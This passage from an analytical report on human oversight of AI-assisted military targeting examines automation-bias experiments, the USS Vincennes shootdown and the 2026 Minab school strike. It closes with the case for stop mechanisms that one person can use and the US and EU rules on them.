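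The difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public is more convincing, but military training may not be the cause. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, little better than guessing, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public also had three years of exposure to AI between the two surveys. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an operator who opens an AI-generated target file sees the machine's answer first.

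An Australian experiment found no statistically significant effect of AI advice, whether the advice was correct or incorrect. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers video clips through the sight of a simulated remote weapon. A person appeared near friendly troops, holding something that might be a gun, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had about 20 seconds to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of image-recognition software. What the person was holding mattered far more than the labels, and in one set of clips trainees made many more mistakes when it was a camera than when it was a rifle.

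Dobos and colleagues told the trainees that the labels could be wrong, so the trainees may have ignored the labels altogether. The trainees could also see the person for themselves. The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but it is good evidence that people do not automatically defer to a machine when they have a clear view of the target.

People seem to defer more to an AI when the case is hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the change was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Low-confidence cases are the ones a staff would send to a human reviewer.

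*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, although they had the image in front of them. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how accurate the radiologists would have been without one.

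Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports a similar result from 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. It adds that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to check. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

### Earlier experiments on simulated killing

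*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants had almost no way to check an AI's advice. According to The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*, participants briefly saw eight target photographs marked as friend or foe, then had to decide quickly whether to carry out simulated drone strikes on individual targets. A robot or other AI adviser gave a second opinion, which was random. The researchers had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, yet two-thirds let it influence their decisions. The experiments had 135 and 423 participants, according to the Houston Herald.

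UC Merced, Holbrook's university, reported that first choices were right about 70% of the time and final choices about 50%. The 50% figure is probably rough, because random advice should contradict about half of first choices, and accuracy would fall that far only if people switched every time the advice disagreed with them. If they switched two-thirds of the time, accuracy would fall to about 57%, which is still a substantial loss.

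When the robot happened to agree with them, participants almost always kept their answer and felt significantly more confident in it. This may matter as much as the reversals, because confidence that rises after meaningless agreement makes people less receptive to the next objection. The participants appear to have taken the task seriously, since the researchers first showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

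*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the original aircraft experiment, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. That last group was small, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's questions about AI correctly. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator more trusting without making them better at spotting errors.

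These experiments suggest that an operator's own evidence is the best protection against a machine's errors. The Australian trainees could see the person and ignored the labels, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of some photographs and often deferred to the machine. The radiologists show that seeing the evidence is not enough if it is ambiguous. A strike reviewer looking at a grainy overhead image of a roof is probably in a position more like the radiologists' than the trainees'.

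### Time, rank and volume

Time pressure makes an operator's own check less reliable, so other evidence should count for relatively more. Suppose an operator doubts an AI output that is right 80% of the time. If the operator's check is also 80% accurate, the operator should put the chance that the AI is right at 50%. If hurry cuts the check's accuracy to 60%, the doubt divides the odds by only 1.5, and the chance is 73%. An experiment on matching faces, cited in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), found that people rely more on automation under time pressure. Some of that reliance is reasonable, but it means that the human check contributes less in a faster chain.

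A single approval from a senior officer can start a cascade. Suppose a senior officer whose evidence is right 90% of the time approves first. A junior officer whose contrary evidence is right 80% of the time then sees odds of 9 to 4, or a 69% chance, that approval is right, and goes along, as does everyone after. If the junior officer speaks first, the group hears both pieces of evidence. The Mishnah, a Jewish legal code of about 200 CE, has the judges in capital cases give their opinions starting from the side of the bench, where the junior members sat. Refusing a superior can also damage an officer's career. Major Hering lost his just for asking about an order he had not received.

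The number of cases may matter most, because operators who review many files learn to distrust their own doubts. If an operator whose judgement is right 80% of the time reviews 100 files in a day, one of which is bad, they will doubt about 20 of the good files and probably the bad one too. About 4% of these doubts will be justified. If each takes half an hour to resolve, resolving them all would take more than ten hours, so most will go unresolved. After a few weeks, the operator will have learned from experience that their doubts are nearly always wrong.

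With AI, each person handles more cases. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit of 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. They also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, much as people check a reliable colleague's work less carefully.

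### A doubt on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, Iran, for Dubai seven minutes earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and by their transponder signals.

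| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only Mode III, code 6760, a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II, code 1100, a military signal linked to Iran's F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
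| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, between three and four miles from the centre | Veering into an attack position |

The error began about three minutes into the flight. A crew member had selected the aircraft on his console as it took off, but the device that reads transponder signals did not follow it and kept reading signals from near Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew member announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal network, and another labelled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

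A minute later an officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing. He jumped up and told Rogers and the officer coordinating air defence that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label, and no one seems to have followed up the suggestion. The officer had given his conclusion without saying that the aircraft was climbing. The large screen did not show altitude, but anyone with a console could have checked that claim.

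Sailors on a second American ship, USS Sides, also thought the aircraft was civilian. Two recalled identifying it as a regular Iranian passenger flight and telling the officer in charge of their ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense report, which has many deletions, contains no record of Sides passing any of this to Vincennes.

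Rogers also had approval from a superior. In the same minute as the "COMAIR" remark, the Vincennes crew told the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching and that they planned to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, on condition that they warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check the identification, so his approval rested entirely on what the crew had told him and, like the repeated output in the earlier example, added no independent confirmation.

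In the last half-minute before the decision to fire, a petty officer began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Three others supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The air-defence officer, who said he "had no reason to doubt them", passed the report on to Rogers without looking at his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

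Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer had unconsciously fitted the data to an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Or he may have misread the falling range as a falling altitude. Some of the later testimony may also have been confused, since the aircraft really was at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. In the previous month, American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft, and 125 were Iranian military while only two were airliners. But ships mainly challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, so these figures understate how common airliners were. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one air-traffic centre in the region. Crew members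 had checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude and transponder code, but the crew acted on spoken reports that contradicted both. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. Kahn and colleagues cite the case as algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. That overstates what Aegis did. Crowe pointed out that it could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement.

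The wrong reports then went further up the chain. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* records that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. He was repeating the ship's reports without any further evidence, but the claims carried more authority coming from him.

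Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors decided the outcome. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the final report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft would still have been approaching a ship in battle and ignoring its warnings. A climb would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles and waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. Since one missing sign of an attack had made him wait, a correct altitude report might have done the same, although by then he had less than a minute left.

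## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the checks that did not stop it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school shared a block with a Revolutionary Guards naval base that the US military was attacking. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile hit, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called parents to collect them, but the second missile hit the prayer room.

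Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations put the total at 175 or more (The Independent, *Old intelligence and AI?*, 2026), while Just Security gives at least 165, including parents. Senator Kaine (2026) wrote of more than 150 in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Bloomberg's investigation in September counted at least 123 children, according to a partisan newsletter (Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). The highest figures come from Iranian officials, who had a motive to exaggerate but also access to the site.

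The missiles were almost certainly American. Munitions experts matched fragments to the Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to have, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door that day. Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school compound. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility as of 20 September, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

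### From an old record to a launch

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyses foreign forces for the Pentagon, had labelled the school building as part of the base. The table shows the steps from that label to the launch.

| Stage | What staff checked, and against what | Who could have halted it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence record | What the building was for, against imagery reportedly seven years old | An analyst able to change the entry |
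| Target list | Whether the site was a lawful target, against that record | A military lawyer, or the senior officer who approved the listing |
| Maven Smart System | Not publicly known; some staff expected it to spot stale data | A user who looked further |
| Human review | Normally, whether each target is still valid; not known for Minab | A reviewer who flagged an anomaly |
| Approval | The target file, which relied on the record | The commander |
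| Launch | Not publicly known | Anyone able to cancel the missiles |

The label had once been correct. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. These details come from *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), the Turkish outlet Harici's account of CNN's reporting. Just Security adds that the site lost its watchtowers and gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard.

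Old imagery may not fully explain the strike, though most accounts blame it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence had been up for about three years, and images from 2018 already showed the colourful walls and a football pitch. Anyone checking whether the site was a school should have been able to tell from the old imagery. People probably kept renewing the label without checking this.

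The label was in the Modernized Integrated Database, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder notes that congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020, and that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), based on Semafor's interviews with former military leaders, describes the legal review that normally comes next. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets built up over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and they would have removed a target they knew to be a school. Although the lawyers could object to the target, Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's label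 would not have uncovered the mistake.

Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser who had called in thousands of air strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that targeting staff often work from outdated imagery. He said an image is only a starting point, and nobody should strike just because one agency has supplied a picture and a description. Under American doctrine, targeting officers should likewise review all available sources instead of accepting an inherited label.

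### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System is strike-planning software built by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports, and lets users plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest and rank targets and recommend munitions. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a commander can ask for a list of radar stations or senior enemy officers, and after an attack the software can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Anthropic's language model Claude scanned and summarised documents for the system.

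The Pentagon regards this speed as a success. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a video quoted by ABC17 News that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems for the same work. Stanley (2026) told a House committee in written testimony in May that the Iran campaign had brought four times as many users and eight times as much daily AI data consumption. The Decoder reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

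Maven probably did not find the Minab site. Albergotti's sources said that the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed target that had probably been on Central Command's list for years. According to Common Dreams, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. Neither question has been answered publicly.

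### The last human checks

In the final 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers normally look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images for changes. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this at Minab, but they thought reviewers who saw only the old information would have had little reason to.

American doctrine also includes *target vetting*, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. If it did, the people doing the vetting missed a school that was visible from space, perhaps because they consulted the same record, and they needed better information. If Central Command skipped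 the vetting, the step needs to be compulsory.

Time was short. The number of reviewers is not public, but suppose, for illustration, that 20 had to re-check 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Working without a break, each would handle 50 targets and have just under half an hour for each one. That is long enough to open a recent image and search a map, but hardly long enough to resolve a serious doubt.

The approving commander was the last person known to have had a formal veto. Newswav quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying during the campaign that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A human does seem to have made the final decision at Minab.

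The public record does not show whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles, and this is one of its most important gaps. Before the next missile arrived, parents had begun receiving calls saying their children had survived. Just Security asks whether targeting officers knew the result of the first strike, or whether staff had programmed all the missiles in advance with no further decision to make. If they had, anyone who correctly objected after the first explosion would have had no remaining decision to veto.

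### Two warnings that stopped nothing

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official targeting database, so the information did not reach commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. In his letter to Hegseth, Kaine asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why this one stayed on the list. He asked for answers by 14 August.

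The other warning was automatic. Three anonymous sources told CNN that both the old database and MARS showed that records on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. The sources said they did so for "expediency" (also reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026), and two of them said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

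*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds from the same sources that Pentagon leaders kept pressing officers for more targets in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts therefore updated the most urgent records first, such as those for missile launchers and aircraft. The base at Minab was a fixed site and a lower priority, so they did not update its record.

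This ordering was sensible, since a launcher can move overnight and a building cannot. But that was also a reason to postpone the strike. A naval base that posed no immediate threat would still have been there a day or two later, after somebody had checked a recent photograph. Waiting has a real drawback, because the first hours of a war offer surprise and people and equipment leave a base once the bombing starts, but it is a smaller one than letting a missile launcher escape.

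The two warnings failed for different reasons. The analyst knew in 2019 that the building had changed but could not stop a strike on it, and the analyst's specific note did not reach anyone with authority over the target. The alerts did reach people with authority, but they concerned only the age of the data, and apparently so many records carried them that they did not single out the school. Several people in the chain had a formal veto over this target, but nobody had an effective one. As far as anyone outside the inquiry knows, a senior officer who could have stopped the strike in 2026 had not heard that the target was a school.

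### Whether AI was to blame

Within days of the strike, people suspected that AI was to blame. In March, Albergotti's sources rejected this and blamed the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because a simple internet search would have revealed it. Reuters had found the school in Iranian business listings. A person familiar with the matter also told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list, and people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data.

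Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises their findings as outdated intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it.

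These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile, because people made the original mistake and other people then expected software to catch it. Albergotti's point that AI could have found the school with a search is probably right, but it supports the September findings, because some staff apparently believed that Maven was already doing this kind of work. The officials who spoke in September deserve somewhat more weight, since they took part in the inquiry and spoke much later. Still, every party has an interest, since it suits a command to blame the software and the company that sells it to blame the data.

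If the September account is right, some people in the chain believed in a check that did not exist. That can be worse than knowingly having no check, because reviewers are less likely to verify a record if they think a machine has already done so. The lapse resembles the experiments in which people missed events that a monitoring aid had failed to announce. As far as anyone outside the inquiry knows, Maven did not give its users false information about the school, but they seem to have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Just Security makes the related point that a tool which imports an old label without checking it can make the label seem better supported by analysis than it is.

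The September account does not fit easily with CNN's. If the databases already flagged stale records, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to do so. The staff who relied on Maven may not have been the commanders who passed over the alerts, or the alerts may not have carried over into Maven, so that its users saw the target without the warning. Only the inquiry could settle this, and the answer matters because it would distinguish a software fault from a decision to ignore the alerts.

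Staff cuts are the other disputed cause. Harici reports that Hegseth's prewar cuts reduced Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one full-time employee. Erfan lists staff cuts among the findings Bloomberg reported, and Hürriyet Daily News quotes a former Pentagon official who called the strike a natural result of the cuts. These specialists had more reason than anyone else in the chain to ask whether a target might be innocent, so they were probably a more independent check than another targeting officer would be. But ten specialists could not have examined thousands of targets closely, and nobody has shown that they would have reached this one.

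### An inquiry that the public has not seen

The US military normally assesses a strike in three phases. Three sources told Cohen, for the CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the military had completed the first two phases within a week and that these indicated the United States was responsible. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third phase, which the sources called unprecedented for such a high-profile strike.

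A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, announced in March under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third phase. This had some merit, because the DIA supplied the faulty label and its own review would not have been an independent check. But the sources said that Central Command shared what investigators learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If other old labels were wrong, those commanders needed to know quickly.

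The general submitted a first version of the report to Central Command in April, and Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final accounting. Chennamkulath wrote in late September that the full report remained unpublished. The official who spoke to CNN blamed the delay on the complexity of failures that went back years. That may be true, but the delay has left the findings with the command under investigation for months.

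Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Public satellite images show that the building was a school, separate from the base. Reports of the analyst's note, the alerts and the reliance on Maven come from anonymous officials, some of whom spoke to more than one news organisation. The public does not know who approved the target, what that person saw on the screen, whether anyone raised an objection in the last two days, or how many of the other targets had equally old records.

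The missing details also affect who can be blamed, and for what. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Just Security, writing before CNN reported the alerts, considers a war-crimes prosecution unlikely without evidence of intent and a charge of neglecting a duty more realistic. A commander who passed over a warning that the data was old is in a worse position than one who received no warning, but passing over that warning is still different from knowing about the school.

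### One failure among thousands of targets

The Minab strike is an example of common-cause failure. The target list, the legal review and the approval all seem to have depended on one wrong label, so several people who could have refused the strike had the same reason to let it proceed. Repeated reviews over the years added little because the reviewers apparently went back to the same entry.

The reported path of the label from one stage to the next is better evidence of a common cause at Minab than the outcome alone, which could also have occurred if the reviewers' errors were independent. Suppose four fully independent reviewers each miss 40% of wrong records, the rate in the example of the three officers. All four would miss about 2.6% of them (0.4⁴). If a list of several thousand targets contained 40 wrong records, on average about one would get past all four reviewers.

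The case also complicates the advice to keep sources separate. The analyst's tool was separate from the main database and held better information, but this did not help because nothing connected the tool to the people choosing targets. An approval chain also needs a way for disagreements between sources to reach someone who can act on them. Merging the two databases could have gone wrong too, if the older label had overwritten the newer note.

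The Minab strike provides much less evidence about the other ways a veto can weaken. No public account describes an officer who doubted the target but deferred to colleagues, so the case cannot be used to test the effect of deference. There is also no record of how long each reviewer spent on the file, so it is impossible to tell whether people checked less carefully because others were checking too. The voting rule cannot explain the outcome either, because nobody is known to have refused, and even a rule requiring unanimous approval does not stop a strike that everyone approves.

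The strike also can't be used to estimate the system's error rate. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by The Decoder. We can't infer from one known school how many other targets were wrong, or how many bad ones reviewers had removed beforehand. For Minab, the public has one failure and no count of successes, which is as unsuitable for estimating how often one person's check works as the record of the 1979 to 1983 missile alarms, which includes only averted disasters.

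### Testimony that approval may not be control

On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is doing more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, which leaves people less time to intervene. The hearing was probably the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, whose witnesses included Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. No listed witness represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so the criticism went largely unanswered there.

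The Minab strike supports the witnesses' main point, though perhaps not in the way they had in mind. According to the available accounts, a person approved the target, but the approval gave no protection because the file was wrong. Slowing the process down would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to consult another source, since rereading the same entry could still have led the officer to approve the strike.

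Congress knows little about how approval works in practice. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said in NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* that he did not know whether a person is always involved in approving strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added. His committee has therefore not been in a position to check Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision. Even if it did check, it would learn only that somebody had approved each strike, not whether that person had any real chance of spotting a mistake.

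### Central Command's new checks

After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Explicitly assigning software to look for outdated records is a reasonable response to overreliance on AI if staff expected Maven to do this and it was not.

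How much the new layer adds depends on what it compares the records with, and it is not publicly clear which sources Central Command has chosen. Software that reads the same database can spot an old date or conflicting entries, but the databases were already producing alerts about old data before the war. Software that compares old and new satellite images would probably notice a fence, a sports field and children. Some targeting experts hope for an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would provide independent information. A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, but the DIA's faulty record was a non-AI source.

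An alert that singles out a few targets is also harder to ignore. In a hypothetical list of 3,000 targets, 1,000 have old records, and five of those 1,000 are now civilian buildings. A warning based on age flags all 1,000, so only one flag in 200 points to a real mistake. A map search that finds four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the correct targets produces about 34 flags, and roughly one in eight is a real mistake. A commander in a hurry might approve the targets without checking 1,000 flags, but could reasonably have someone check all 34. The map search misses one civilian building that the age warning would have caught, if anyone had acted on it.

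Public maps may be wrong or out of date, and an enemy who knows that American software uses them could label a barracks as a school. That would cause false stops, and after enough of them, staff might start to dismiss the flags. Recent satellite images are harder to fake on a large scale, so using both sources would work better than using either alone.

Central Command also has to decide what happens after the software flags a target. Before the war, a senior officer could approve a target whose record carried a warning. If that is still possible, a strike on a school may go ahead even after the new checks flag it.

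## How to build and regulate a stop that one person can use

Central Command's new software may flag more bad records, but a person still has to act on a flag to stop anything. Some workplaces already let one junior person halt dangerous work, and their experience is the nearest thing to evidence on what makes people willing and able to use that power.

### Workplaces where one person can halt the work

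| Setting | Who can call a stop | What happens next | Who restarts the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force training flights | Any participant, by radioing "knock it off" | Every aircraft stops manoeuvring and answers with its call sign | Usually the flight leader |
| US Army firing ranges | Anyone who sees something unsafe, by calling "cease fire" | All firing stops at once | The officer running the range |
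| Toyota assembly lines | Any worker, by pulling a cord | A team leader comes to look, and the line stops if the fault remains when the car reaches the end of the station | The team leader |
| An intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital | The nurse watching a doctor insert a catheter | The doctor stops and corrects the missed step | Doctor and nurse together |

The best outcome figures come from the hospital. A catheter in a large vein can carry bacteria into the blood. *Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz, Pronovost and colleagues, 2004) describes five changes, including a checklist and a right for nurses to stop any doctor who broke the guidelines. Infections fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days in early 1998 to zero in late 2002. They also fell in a comparison unit at the same hospital, from 5.7 to 1.6, so some of the improvement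 would probably have happened anyway. The figures also don't separate the effect of the nurses' right to stop from that of the other four changes.

At Toyota's Kentucky plant, a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and about one of those pulls stopped the line, according to Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study. The team leader dealt with the rest while the car was still moving. At Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that copied the idea in 2002, safety alerts from staff rose from a few a month to more than ten a month within about three years. The increase more likely reflects growing confidence in the system than growing danger.

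There seem to be no public counts of "knock it off" or "cease fire" calls. Both rules also apply mainly to training, where a false stop wastes fuel or an afternoon on the range. A command could borrow the mechanics of these calls, but it should expect false stops to do more harm in combat, where they can get people killed.

A right to stop also doesn't help when the people who hold it see no reason to use it, as happened with the reviewers at Minab. In 2010, workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had authority to halt the job, but the crew talked themselves into accepting a failed pressure test and nobody called a stop. The well blew out that evening, killing eleven people.

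### What the American and European rules cover

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, is the main American rule on weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Because the directive applies to weapons, it probably does not cover planning software such as Maven, which suggests targets but does not fire at them.

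In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put more detailed rules into its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), each system would need supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe for manual control, monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Like most of the governments' nuclear pledges, the ban therefore protects the final decision more than the information used to make it.

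Most of this comes from the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" comes from Senator Mark Kelly. Under the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), commanders and operators must be able to exercise that responsibility over the use of force. Kelly got a provision to that effect into the defence bill, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

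The committee weakened some of the wording. Coons and Reed wanted "continuous and rigorous human oversight", but the committee changed this to "appropriate human oversight" in its version, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The duty to let operators supervise a weapon and terminate its use of force applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a programme office could argue that a fast or distant weapon cannot practicably have a stop.

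The committee's bill also covers "artificial intelligence capabilities", which could include Maven. It grades weapons by the danger to human life if they fail, but it grades AI capabilities by whether they use private personal data or would damage the mission if they failed. If software put a school on a target list, the danger to the pupils would not be a reason to give it the stricter grade. It is also uncertain whether the Coons-Reed bill would cover Maven, because it exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapons.

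None of this was law in early December. The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and provides for a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its title on research includes sections on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office and on autonomy in unmanned ships, but neither heading shows whether operators will get the means of intervention that the Senate committee proposed. Negotiators often drop or soften such provisions, so the June wording is a proposal to check against the final act. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards.

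Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is more explicit about stopping. Once it takes effect, it will require that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to disregard or reverse its output and interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. However, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Whether silence stops the action

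When an attack requires an operator's approval, the operator can stop it by not responding, but an enemy can also stop it by jamming the operator's link. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy. It also points out that a weapon that can't be recalled is the most likely to cause unintended escalation, because nobody can correct it.

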